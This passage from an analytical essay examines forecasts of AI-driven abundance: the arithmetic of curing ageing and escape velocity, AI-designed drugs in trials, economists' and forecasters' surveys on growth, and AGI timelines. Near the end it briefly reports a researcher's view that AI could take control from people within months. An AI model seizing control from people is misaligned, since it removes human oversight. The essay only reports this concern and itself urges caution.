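Korinek thinks the problem is worst between countries. The United States could tax data centres on its own soil, but a country without any would depend on American generosity. Musk promised better medical care to everyone in the world, so his version of the forecast depends on transfers across borders on a scale no government has proposed.

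### Living without a job

Evidence about wellbeing without work comes from people whose situations differ from the one in the popular forecast. *Marienthal* (1933), by Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel, describes an Austrian village after its textile factory closed. The unemployed had far more time to read but borrowed fewer library books, and their days lost their structure. They were also poor, and had lost their work while people elsewhere still had theirs.

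Lottery winners gain money without losing their jobs. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) found that Swedes who won large prizes remained more satisfied with their lives over a decade later, with smaller effects on happiness and mental health. But most winners kept working, so the study is better evidence about the effects of wealth than about the effects of not working.

Neither group lived in a society where nobody had to work. The shame of unemployment might fade if everyone were out of work, as it does for pensioners. Restrepo worries about a loss that might remain even then. Work gives people the sense that others would miss them if they stopped, and he thinks that in an economy run by machines they would not be missed. They might still be missed in a family, a choir or a football team, where people already count on one another without pay. Thompson and colleagues suggest that richer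 people might want fulfilling work for its own sake, in which case some would keep working even if a machine could do the job better.

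## Test the promise of immortality

The last step in the popular story is the defeat of ageing, which headlines often call immortality. The word covers at least five promises, and some are far harder to keep than others:

- Curing diseases means that people no longer die of cancer, heart failure and so on, although their bodies still age.
- Slowing ageing means that the body wears out more gradually, so all of those diseases arrive later.
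- Reversing ageing means repairing a body that is already old.
- Escape velocity means that treatments improve so fast that people's remaining life expectancy stops shrinking as they get older.
- Never dying means surviving accidents, murder and war as well.

Doctors have mostly cured or managed single diseases. Blagosklonny (2021), in *No limit to maximal lifespan in humans*, argues that this is why average lifespan has risen while the maximum has not. In animals, treatments that slow ageing delay many diseases together and also raise maximum lifespan. The most medicine could ever offer is "medical immortality", in which people are immune to disease and old age but can still be killed. The term and its definition come from a book quoted in *Should we treat aging as a disease?*

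### What a cure for cancer would add

In 1825 the actuary Benjamin Gompertz discovered that an adult's risk of dying grows by a constant factor with each year of age. It doubles about every eight years, according to *Late-life mortality is underestimated because of data errors*. *A unifying theory of aging and mortality* gives the law as m = α · e^(βt), where m is the death rate at age t. For American men between 2010 and 2019 it estimates β at 0.085, a doubling time of 8.2 years. Recorded death rates rise more slowly after about 80, though bad data may explain part of the slowdown.

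Halving the death rate at every age therefore gives each person the risk of someone eight years younger, and adds about eight years to a young adult's life. If doctors prevented a share c of deaths at every age, the gain in years would be roughly:

8 × log₂(1 / (1 − c))

Cancer causes about a quarter of deaths in Germany, so the formula puts the gain from curing it at 3.3 years. Gandjour (2021), in *The price of curing cancer*, used full German death tables and got 3.25 years for a newborn. He cites estimates of 3.6 to 4.1 years for the Netherlands and 2 to 3 years for the United States. The gain is small because most people who die of cancer are old and would have died of something else fairly soon.

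Past medical progress shows the same pattern. Life expectancy in Spain rose by 9.0 years for men and 8.1 years for women between 1980 and 2024. Llorca, Gómez-Acebo and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in life expectancy due to trends in cancer mortality rates*, attribute only 0.62 years of the men's gain and 0.80 years of the women's to falling cancer deaths.

The same arithmetic limits the gains from curing everything else. Preventing nine deaths in ten at every age would add about 27 years to life expectancy, and preventing 99 in 100 would add about 53. To reach the life expectancy of 150 that Amodei suggested, doctors would have to prevent about 99.8% of deaths at every age. Curing diseases one at a time is unlikely to achieve that, so the bolder promises depend on treating ageing itself.

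### De Grey's argument for escape velocity

The biogerontologist Aubrey de Grey set out the best-known argument that people now alive could live for many centuries. De Grey (2004), in *Escape Velocity*, reasons as follows:

1. Ageing is damage that builds up in cells and molecules as a side effect of the body's normal working. It falls into seven categories, and researchers can already foresee a treatment for each.
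2. Repairing the damage can do more than slowing it. Drugs that imitate a very low-calorie diet extend the lives of mice considerably, but they would probably give people about the same number of extra years as mice, not the same percentage.
3. The first repair treatments might add 30% to healthy lifespan, which would give the first patients about 20 more years.
4. Researchers would use those 20 years to develop better treatments, which would add another 30%, and so on.
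5. If death rates at every age fell by more than about 10% a year, people's remaining life expectancy would increase as they got older.

De Grey compares ageing to walking off a cliff. A weak jetpack only delays the landing, but a strong enough one carries the person upwards. People already frail when the first treatments arrived would die before the next ones, while people slightly younger might never become frail. He concludes that the first person to reach 1,000 would probably be only five to ten years younger than the first to reach 150.

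He thought effective treatments for people were at least 25 years away and might take 100. As an earlier milestone, he proposed tripling the remaining lifespan of mice that were two-thirds of the way through a normal life. He expected that researchers with about $100 million a year would have a high chance of doing this within ten years.

The fifth step is sound. If a person's risk of death doubles every eight years, it rises by about 9.1% a year. To cancel that rise, death rates at every age must fall by 1 − 2^(−1/8), or about 8.3%, each year. De Grey's 10% is a rounded version of this figure.

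The table shows what different rates of progress would do for a 30-year-old whose risk of dying this year is 0.07%, assuming progress continues for the rest of their life.

| Yearly fall in death rates at every age | Average age at death |
|---|---|
| None | 79 |
| 2% | 91 |
| 4% | 110 |
| 6% | 155 |
| 8% | about 470 |
| 8.3% | about 1,460 |

Most of the gain occurs near the escape-velocity threshold, so small errors in a forecast of medical progress make a large difference there. Past progress was far below that threshold. Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues (2026) measured the risk of dying in three age groups between 35 and 84 across Western Europe in *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*. In each decade from 1992 to 2019, that risk fell by between 0.7% and 2.4% a year, depending on age and sex. Escape velocity requires a decline about 3.5 to 12 times as fast.

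The fall in death rates also has to last. Suppose AI compressed a century of progress, in which death rates fell by 2% a year, into ten years, much as Amodei hopes. Death rates would then fall by 18% a year, far beyond escape velocity, but the total fall would be 87%. That would add about 23 years of life, after which people would age as before.

The fourth step is the weakest part of the argument. To keep pace, new treatments would have to cut the remaining death rate at every age by about 82% every 20 years. They would also have to repair some damage that was new to science, since nobody has lived to 150 and doctors don't know what would kill a person of that age. De Grey expects researchers to anticipate such problems. They might, particularly with much better AI, but success with the first treatments would be only limited evidence that later ones would work.

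### A thousand years is not for ever

Suppose medicine did all this and held everyone's risk of dying at 0.1% a year, roughly that of a healthy young adult. People would live another 1,000 years on average. Half would die within about 690 years, and about one in 22,000 would survive for 10,000 years.

If the yearly risk of death stays constant, however small it is, everyone eventually dies. A person would have a chance of living for ever only if their yearly risk kept shrinking fast enough for all the future risks to add up to a finite total. If the risk started at 0.1% and fell by 1% a year without end, the total would be 10%, and about 90% of people would never die. But the risk from accidents, violence and natural disasters would have to keep falling too, and no treatment for ageing affects that.

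### What death records show

The best-known sceptical study is by S. Jay Olshansky, a public health researcher at the University of Illinois at Chicago, and three colleagues. They compared death rates from 1990 to 2019 in the eight countries where people live longest, along with Hong Kong and the United States, according to Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit*. Life expectancy rose more slowly over that period almost everywhere except South Korea and Hong Kong.

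Olshansky's team also estimated that, on average, about 5% of girls and 2% of boys born in 2019 would reach 100. The highest figures were in Hong Kong, at 12.8% and 4.4%. Healio's *Advances in life expectancy have slowed* (2024) quotes the team's view that 15% of women and 5% of men reaching 100 would be an optimistic ceiling for most countries this century, unless somebody develops drugs that slow ageing.

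The team concluded that "radical life extension" was implausible this century, but *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?* defines the phrase as a gain of only about 0.3 years of life expectancy per calendar year, the pace of the twentieth century. Escape velocity is more than three times as fast. The same article reports that raising men's life expectancy from 82 to 83 would require death rates to fall by 9.5%, close to the 8.3% given by the eight-year rule. Raising women's from 88 to 89 would require a fall of 20.3%, so the rule may underestimate the reduction needed in the longest-lived groups.

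These figures describe what happens in a given year. *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) instead estimates how long people born in the same year will live, using six forecasting methods and data from 23 rich countries. In the countries with the longest lives, life expectancy rose by about 0.46 years with each birth year from 1900 to 1938. If that had continued, people born in 1980 would live to 100 on average. For people born between 1939 and 2000, the forecast gains are 37 to 52% smaller under most methods, and no birth year is forecast to average 100.

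When Andrade and colleagues tested the forecasting methods on people born between 1919 and 1938, several underestimated how long those people lived. For the longest-lived countries, the error was 13 to 79% of the gap the forecasts now predict, so the slowdown is probably real but could be smaller than forecast.

Over half of the slowdown comes from children under five, because so few now die that hardly any deaths are left to prevent. In Switzerland, people over 60 account for only 5% of it. The slowdown is therefore weak evidence about whether old age is becoming harder to treat. But future gains must come almost entirely from older people, for whom each extra year is harder to gain. When Andrade and colleagues doubled the expected fall in death rates, Swiss gains rose from 0.20 to 0.32 years per birth year, still well below the earlier 0.52.

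### The limits that people have already passed

Bonnet and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion from data on 450 regions in 13 Western European countries, home to about 400 million people. In the regions with the lowest life expectancy, men's life expectancy rose by about four months a year in the 1990s but only two in the 2010s. In the tenth of regions with the highest life expectancy, gains stayed fairly steady, at about two and a half months a year for men and one and a half for women. If human lifespan were close to a limit, gains should have slowed most in those regions.

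However, the regions in that leading group changed. The western part of Inner London rose from 132nd place to first for men between 2005 and 2019. Some of the steady progress may come from healthy, well-paid people moving to successful cities. The regions that led in the 1990s have slowed down.

Bonnet and colleagues also point out that people have exceeded several limits that past researchers set on human longevity. In the 1960s many thought that progress was nearly over because doctors had beaten most infectious diseases. Then deaths from heart disease fell sharply. The demographers Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel found that women's life expectancy in the leading country had risen by about three months a year for 160 years.

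Olshansky's forecast shows how hard such limits can be to test. In 1990 he called it "highly unlikely" that average life expectancy would exceed 85. Life expectancy in Spain is now 86.5 years for women and 81.4 for men, so Spain has passed his limit only if men are excluded.

This history is a good reason to distrust anyone who names a maximum life expectancy, but it gives little reason to expect escape velocity. Even as life expectancy passed the old limits, it never rose by more than a few months a year. That progress also hasn't raised the record for the longest life, which Jeanne Calment set when she died at 122.

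The two sides agree more than the headlines suggest. Olshansky's team wrote that its limits "are not brick walls", and de Grey accepts that lifespans will rise by no more than another decade without a breakthrough against ageing. He objects to the word "implausible" because the study gives no evidence about whether a breakthrough will come. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits for now* includes a similar reply, that past data cannot show whether people will break the limit. I think this objection is right, because the studies are strong evidence about a future without treatments for ageing, whereas in the popular story AI discovers them.

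### Where AI can save time

A new drug usually takes 10 to 15 years to get from the choice of a biological target to approval. According to *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier*, human trials take a median of 8.3 years of that time, and only about 7.9% of the drugs that enter them are approved. AI affects each stage differently.

To develop a drug, researchers choose a target, which is a molecule in the body whose activity the drug should change, and then look for a substance that changes it safely. AI has sped up both steps. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* describes how Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein TNIK as a target for a deadly lung-scarring disease and to design a drug against it. Researchers went from the target to a candidate drug in about 18 months.

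But even if AI made all of this work instant, the tests in people would still take years. Based on the figures above, instant discovery would save roughly two to seven years per drug. AI could save more by choosing drugs that are less likely to fail, so how AI-chosen drugs perform in human trials matters more than how quickly they are discovered.

Regulatory approval is a smaller obstacle than many people assume. Pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (September 2026) reported that the FDA, the American drug regulator, had begun reviewing a new psoriasis pill, zasocitinib, and would decide by mid-March. If regulators worked instantly, patients would get the drug about half a year sooner.

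### AI-designed drugs in human trials

Drug trials usually have three phases. Phase 1 mainly tests safety, phase 2 tests for signs that the drug works, and phase 3 tests it in more patients. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an analysis that counted 75 AI-discovered molecules in trials since 2015. Nearly 90% of those that finished phase 1 succeeded, compared with 40 to 65% of drugs in the past. About 40% succeeded in phase 2, which is no better than usual.

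*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* takes the difference as a sign that AI is good at designing well-behaved molecules but not yet at knowing which targets will help patients. ProMarket argues that AI can learn the rules of chemistry because people know them, but not the rules of a disease that nobody understands. Even the phase 1 advantage may partly reflect caution, since many AI projects chose targets that researchers already knew to be fairly safe.

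If AI improved only phase 1 success, raising it to 90%, the share of drugs that won approval would still rise from 7.9% to between 11% and 18%.

Insilico's lung drug, now called rentosertib, has the most discussed results. In a 12-week phase 2a trial, doctors measured how much air patients could breathe out. AJMC's *AI derived therapy for IPF shows potential in phase 2a trial* reports that patients on the highest dose gained 98 millilitres on average, while those on a placebo lost 20. The uncertainty ranges were wide, from 11 to 186 millilitres for the highest dose and from −116 to 76 for the placebo. Seven patients on the highest dose had serious adverse events, compared with three on the placebo.

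On 9 September 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that the first patient had received rentosertib in a phase 3 trial, which IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* says is planned to include 320 patients. The company called it the world's first phase 3 trial of a drug driven by generative AI, but the IntuitionLabs paper also lists an AI-engineered antibody from Generate:Biomedicines that entered phase 3 in December 2025.

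Zasocitinib is further ahead, though it is less clear how much AI contributed to it. Stein Gold's *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data* (2026) reports a phase 3 trial in which zasocitinib completely cleared the skin of 36.5% of psoriasis patients after 16 weeks, compared with 13.9% for deucravacitinib, an existing pill. IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026) includes zasocitinib in its review and finds that no AI-discovered drug had full FDA approval by October 2026.

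AI drug companies have also had failures. PharmaVoice reports that Verge Genomics' AI-identified drug for the nerve disease ALS never got past phase 1. Recursion, another leading AI drug company, stopped work on its lead drug after disappointing results. *AI in Drug Discovery* reports that BenevolentAI had to cut its workforce by 30% after a failure of its own.

The 40% success rate in this mixed record reflects older software. A drug that finishes phase 2 today came from software several years behind current models, which can now prove famous theorems. Drugs developed with current models will also take years to test, so nobody will have good evidence of how well those models understand disease until around 2030 or later.

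### How long it takes to prove that people live longer

None of these drugs is an approved treatment for ageing. To show that such a treatment works, researchers would have to give it to some people, give others a placebo, and count deaths. The time this takes depends mainly on the size of the effect.

Suppose 10,000 people aged 70 join a trial and half get the treatment. About 2.2% of people that age die each year. The table shows roughly how long the trial would have to run to have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit, by the usual statistical standard.

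| Effect of the treatment | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Death rates halve at once | 5 months |
| Ageing continues at half speed | 6 years |
| Death rates fall by 10% at once | 10 years |

A trial could therefore quickly detect the benefit of a powerful treatment that reversed ageing, which supports Amodei's view that trials are slow mainly because most drugs barely work. A treatment that only slowed ageing would take years to test, even if it eventually did more good, because its benefits would build up gradually. Trials in younger people would also be slow. So few 30-year-olds die that a trial of the same size would need about eight years to detect even a halving of their death rate.

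These times matter for forecasts with a deadline, such as the Metaculus forecast of radical life extension within five years of AGI. Five years may be long enough for a treatment that has a very large immediate effect or was already in trials, but hardly for one that slows ageing.

A successful trial could show that treated 70-year-olds die less often than untreated ones, but it would not prove bolder promises, such as a lifespan of 150 years. Someone who starts treatment at 70 in 2027 would not turn 150 until 2107. AI could help researchers better estimate whether people will live that long, but it cannot shorten the wait. The most recent group whose lifespans Andrade and colleagues could count as fully observed was born in 1938.

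Researchers hope to shorten the wait with ageing clocks, which estimate a person's biological age from measurements such as the proteins in their blood. The Rundown AI's *Insilico's AI-designed drug shows an early aging signal in lung disease patients* discusses the use of such clocks in the rentosertib trial. If a clock reliably predicted survival, researchers could test a treatment in months. But a drug might change the proteins a clock measures without changing how long people live, so researchers would still have to check the clock against actual deaths. The Rundown AI also reports Amodei's June 2026 warning that drug-testing systems may not keep up with the number of drugs AI discovers.

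### Treatments for ageing itself

The evidence that ageing can change comes mostly from animals. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy-Five* gives three examples. Silencing a single gene can nearly double a worm's lifespan. Removing senescent cells can also extend animals' lives. These cells have stopped working properly and release substances that inflame the cells around them. Reprogramming cells has extended the remaining lifespan of animals that were already old.

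Reprogramming comes closest to the promise of reversing ageing. Scientists can turn an adult cell back into something like an embryonic stem cell by switching on a few genes. The cell becomes young again but loses its identity as, for example, a skin cell or a nerve cell. Partial reprogramming switches the genes on only briefly, in the hope that cells will lose the marks of age but keep their identity.

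Getting the dose right throughout the body could be very hard. Too little would have no effect, and too much could make cells lose their function or grow into tumours. *Self-Giving and Reflections on Life Extension*, co-written by a specialist in cancer cell biology, doubts that anyone can strike that balance in all of a person's cells without serious side effects. Those doubts are reasonable, but they rest on today's methods, and a much more capable AI might help scientists control cells better.

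Results in worms are a weak guide to results in people. De Grey himself expects treatments that mimic dieting to help long-lived species proportionally less. An old mouse whose remaining life doubled would live perhaps another year or two, and nobody knows whether the same treatment would give a person two years or twenty. The animal results show that ageing is not fixed, which was once in doubt, but not that anyone can stop it, let alone keep improving treatments fast enough for escape velocity.

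### Copying the mind instead

Some forecasters hope to live on without their bodies through mind uploading, in which a machine would scan a person's brain in enough detail for a computer to run a working copy. The Metaculus crowd thought uploading far less likely than life extension soon after AGI.

An upload would not age, but to make one, engineers would need to scan tens of billions of nerve cells and their connections, and know which details of each cell affect thought and memory. If they succeeded, the copy might behave exactly like the original person and still have no experiences. Philosophers also disagree about whether it would be the same person. If the scan left the original alive, there would be two people with the same memories, and the one in the old body would still expect to die.

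Backups would protect an upload from many accidents. If three copies each had a 1% chance of being destroyed in a given year, and the risks were independent, the chance of losing all three would be one in a million. But the risks would not be independent if one company stored every copy, or if one war or computer virus could reach them all. The upload would also need other people, or machines, to keep paying for its electricity.

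## Read the forecasters' numbers

Models and trial data leave much of the popular story to judgement, so people who want a probability or a date usually quote a survey. Each survey figure is one group's answer to an exact question at a particular time, often based on an assumption the organisers told the group to make. Readers need those details to tell whether two forecasts really disagree.

### What economists expect from very capable AI

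The fullest survey about the economy is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, which Ezra Karger and Otto Kuusela led and published in March 2026. Between October 2025 and February 2026, 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public made forecasts about the United States. They took eight hours on average, and experts earned $100 an hour. The researchers described three levels that AI might reach by the end of 2030:

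- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It writes literature reviews as well as a good PhD student and handles half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI handles almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days. Robots do the dishes as fast as people, and robotaxis drive anywhere a person can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It cuts years of research to months or even days and acts at the level of a highly competent chief executive. Robots can help in any home or factory.

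An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable at it as people are today. The researchers also reminded respondents that laws, habits and technical problems could delay the use of AI.

On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 38.6% chance, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14%. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 12.6% and the public 18.1%. The economists' median for it was only 10%, so a few high answers pull up their average. The 14% is the chance that a panel of experts would pick "rapid" as the closest of the three descriptions, not the chance that everything in that description comes true.

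The table shows the median forecasts for 2050. Growth is the yearly average for 2045–49. Labour force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, which was 62.6% at the start of 2025.

| Group | Growth, overall forecast | Growth, if AI progress is rapid | Participation, overall forecast | Participation, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
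| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

For the rapid scenario, the economists' 80% interval is 1% to 7% for growth and, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, 45.5% to 61% for participation. These intervals describe how unsure a typical economist is, but leave out most of the disagreement between economists. When the researchers pooled everyone's answers, the top of the growth interval rose to 8.4%, and the chance that participation would fall below 45% was about one in seven.

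Growth of 3.5% a year would make the economy about 25% larger in 2050 than economists otherwise expect. They think labour force participation would fall to 59.2% even if AI progressed slowly, mainly because the population is ageing. The researchers therefore attribute only the remaining 4.2 points of the fall, or roughly 10 million jobs, to AI.

Economists' forecasts for the rapid scenario differ sharply from the popular story. They expect the median household to earn $100,000 in 2050 after inflation, compared with $80,610 in 2023. That is only 7% more than in their overall forecast. They expect the richest tenth of households to own 80% of the country's wealth, up from 71%, and average life satisfaction to slip from 6.7 to 6.5 out of 10. They expect unemployment to reach 6%, whereas Amodei has suggested that AI could push it to between 10% and 20% within five years.

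### What the forecasters disagree about

Cunningham, an economist, argued in 2025 that people who disagree about AI's economic effects mostly disagree about how fast AI will improve. Karger and his co-authors found the opposite among their respondents. The economists' growth forecasts for 2025–29 show why. Their medians are 2.0% for slow progress, 2.6% for moderate and 3.3% for rapid. Weighting each by its probability gives:

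0.386 × 2.0% + 0.474 × 2.6% + 0.140 × 3.3% ≈ 2.5%

That matches the economists' overall forecast. If the chance of rapid progress doubled to 28%, and the chances of the other two scenarios shrank in proportion, the overall figure would rise only to 2.6%. If the chance stayed at 14% but economists expected rapid AI progress to bring 30% growth, the figure would rise to about 6.2%. The forecast therefore depends far more on their beliefs about AI's effects than on their beliefs about its pace.

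To measure this more formally, the researchers fitted a probability distribution to each economist's answers, pooled the distributions and split the total variance of the growth forecasts for 2030 into four parts.

| Source of variance | Each economist's own uncertainty | Disagreement between economists |
|---|---|---|
| Growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 16.1% |
| Which scenario happens | 4.9% | 0.3% |

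Most of the variance comes from individual economists being unsure. Nearly all of the disagreement between them is about how much the economy would grow in a given scenario.

This result may not hold for other groups. The pace of AI matters little here because few of these economists think even rapid progress would change growth much. If two people both expected 30% growth from rapid AI, but one gave rapid AI a 7% chance and the other 20%, their overall growth forecasts would differ by more than three percentage points, entirely because they disagreed about the pace of AI.

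The scenarios also stop at 2030. Two people who agree about AI in 2030 may expect very different AI in 2050, and the calculation would count that as disagreement about economics. A superforecaster who took part raises this objection in Bayesian Investor's *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026). The figures for labour force participation are consistent with it, since disagreement within a scenario accounts for 11.6% of the variance in 2030 and 39.7% in 2050.

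A February 2026 survey of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which asked similar questions, supports the researchers' conclusion without relying on this calculation. Panel members thought rapid progress more likely than Karger's respondents did, but their economic forecasts were almost the same. News of faster AI progress since then may therefore have changed economists' growth forecasts very little.

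### A date that depends on a vote

The Forecasting Research Institute asked the same panel about AGI in spring 2026. To count as AGI, a commercial system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost at most five times as much as a person. A footnote to the results paraphrases this as beating "top human performance", which is a higher bar.

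The median expert's 80% chance of AGI this century is the chance that more than half of the panel will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance that it happens by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median date of 2047.

The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century, so it doesn't mean that experts give AGI an even chance of arriving by then. Multiplying by the 80% chance that AGI arrives this century gives about a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50% around 2057. These figures are approximate because the 80% and the dates are medians of separate answers.

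Gizmodo's article on an earlier round, *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, treats AGI and superintelligence as the same thing. A system that meets the panel's definition of AGI could still be worse than the best tenth of professionals, so the panel's date for AGI is not a forecast of when superintelligence will arrive.

The panel also compared AI with past technologies, on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is a change as large as the rise of humans. Experts gave AI's impact by 2040 a 35% chance of being at level 8, 24% at level 9 and 11% at level 10. The superforecasters' figures were almost identical.

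Among people who had also answered in summer 2025, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Level 8 fits the economists' forecasts well, since electricity spread through economies that grew by a few per cent a year. Experts gave a combined 35% to levels 9 and 10, which are harder to reconcile with growth of 2.5%.

An earlier question shows how much wording matters. In November 2025 the panel's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. But the researchers had asked what percentage of panelists would choose "rapid" as the best description of AI in 2030. A forecaster could answer 23% because they are certain that 23% of the panel will choose it, which means they see no chance of a majority. Another could give the same answer because they see a 46% chance that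 exactly half the panel will choose it and a 54% chance that nobody will.

After a reader pointed this out, the Forecasting Research Institute corrected the report and the post announcing it, *Introducing LEAP*. The AGI question does not have this flaw, because forecasters estimate the chance that a majority will agree.

Summaries can go wrong even when the question is sound. Good Judgment, a company that works with superforecasters, complains in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the institute's blog post about another round lost the nuance of the full report.

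The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the panel's next round, which dealt with catastrophes, cybercrime and threats to democracy. The panel's latest AGI dates are therefore from spring 2026, before the Riemann proof and before new evidence led several well-known forecasters to expect superintelligence much sooner.

### Forecasts that moved in November

The AI Futures Project publishes much earlier dates. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) estimates when a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. One of its methods starts from how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo put the speedup at 2 times and guessed that the part above 1 doubles every five months. AI could replace the programmers at a speedup of about 20 times, so the part above 1 must grow from 1 to 19.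 That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of about May 2028.

The starting figure is uncertain because it relies partly on surveys in which Anthropic's staff estimated their own gains. The AI Futures Project thinks the staff probably overestimate those gains. If the true speed-up in August was only 1.1 times, the same method gives October 2029, a delay of only 17 months. The result therefore depends more on whether growth continues than on where it starts.

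Kokotajlo then gave an even chance that AI would be able to take over all AI research before 2029, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without it. On 10 November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved that date into 2027. It also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

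Their main reason was a METR report on Anthropic, summarised in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November.

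A model whose forecast was so far off in August is a weak basis for a precise new date, even though the error suggested faster progress. Lifland's median for AI that matches top experts at nearly everything was 2031 in April 2025 and 2035 that November. A year later he and his colleagues thought it might well arrive before 2028. Forecasters should respond to new evidence, but swings this large show how strongly the dates depend on the latest data.

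*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) noted that the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. Two months later, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, made a much weaker forecast, a 50% chance of AGI within five to ten years.

Readers have also misread the date in the title *AI 2027*. Its authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI, but their medians were later because they spread the rest of the probability over many years after 2027.

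Other people also changed their minds in November. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, thinks AI could take control from people within 6 to 12 months. Christiano wants a pause until alignment and security are much better, and Lifland's team also calls for one. Anyone who cites these early dates to support a promise of abundance should also mention that the people who gave them expect superintelligence to be extremely dangerous.

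### Why growth forecasts run from 3.5% to 100%

The highest and lowest growth figures, 100% and 3.5%, measure different things, so much of the gap between them would remain even if everyone agreed about AI. Binder's 100% is a calculation of how fast a fully automated economy could grow if people reinvested almost everything it made. The AI Futures Project's 85% comes from a scenario that the project recommends but thinks unlikely. The economists' 3.5% is a prediction of official American GDP growth that allows for slow adoption, household consumption, trade wars and an ageing population.

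The blogger Bayesian Investor's forecast is a fairer comparison, because it was a prediction of actual growth made with the same scenarios in mind. The blogger expected the American economy to grow by 32% a year between 2030 and 2050, with an 80% interval from 11% to 85%. Bayesian Investor gave rapid progress a 49% chance, but expected AI and robots to replace most human labour in the 2030s even if progress was only moderate. The blogger thought companies run mostly by AI would then push out slower rivals. The economists, by contrast, mostly reasoned from how earlier technologies had spread.

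The rapid scenario doesn't quite describe superintelligence, so the 3.5% is not a forecast of what superintelligence would do. The scenario's AI can run a company like a highly competent chief executive, which does not far exceed the best humans. The scenario also covers only "most" tasks, and the remaining ones could hold back the economy. But the economists may still have underestimated it, because the growth models require only machines that can replace nearly all workers, and the scenario, with its capable robots, comes close to that.

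Other answers suggest that many economists did not fully accept what the scenario implies. They expected AI to assist with only 24% of working hours in 2030 and 62% in 2050, twenty years after the scenario has AI becoming as cheap and reliable as people at most tasks. Their 25% gain in output is also small. An economy would gain that much if only about a tenth of its spending went on things that became free, assuming an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and workers who can change jobs. One economist entered 20% growth to represent "material utopia for all" and called such numbers somewhat meaningless.

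The survey may have encouraged cautious forecasts. It displayed past growth rates prominently beside the questions, and its designers accept that respondents may have stayed too close to them. The growth questions also don't cover 2030 to 2044, so the answers would not show a boom in the 2030s that had faded by 2045. Some economists expected growth to slow once AI had spread everywhere. However, the modest forecast for household income makes such a boom unlikely, unless hardly any of the gains reached the typical household.

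Bayesian Investor also suspects that the AI company staff who see the largest effects were too busy to take part. Only 147 of the 4,866 invited experts (about 3%) completed the survey. But 38 of the 54 superforecasters (70%) did, and their forecasts were close to the economists'. The low response rate among experts is therefore unlikely to explain most of the caution.

The scenario writers may make the opposite mistake. Their dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, so they are not overall forecasts. If there were a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to push the arrival past 2027, their 35–65% chance of arrival by the end of that year would fall to about 25–46%.

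Tadepalli (2026) makes a more basic objection in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*. METR measured how much AI speeds up AI research, but its report provides no evidence about whether AI could then match top experts in every other field. That may require data that AI can't produce by improving itself. Tadepalli also thinks that extra chips for experiments probably caused some of the acceleration.

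In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) sees strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research and moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion would follow. Mowshowitz reports that METR has found no bottleneck so far, although Anthropic redacted part of the evidence. A shortage that doesn't matter at twice the old speed might matter at ten times that speed. The gap Naam found between test scores and real work is also wider at Google than at OpenAI, with a ratio of 41.

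The AI Futures Project allows for bottlenecks. In August, Lifland moved his dates later because of possible shortages of data and mistakes in the model. Halstead lowered the chance of automated programming by January 2030 from the model's 70% to 60%. But these were personal adjustments to a model that mostly treats the step beyond AI research as similar to the steps before it. The weak results on open-ended work are a reason to doubt that.

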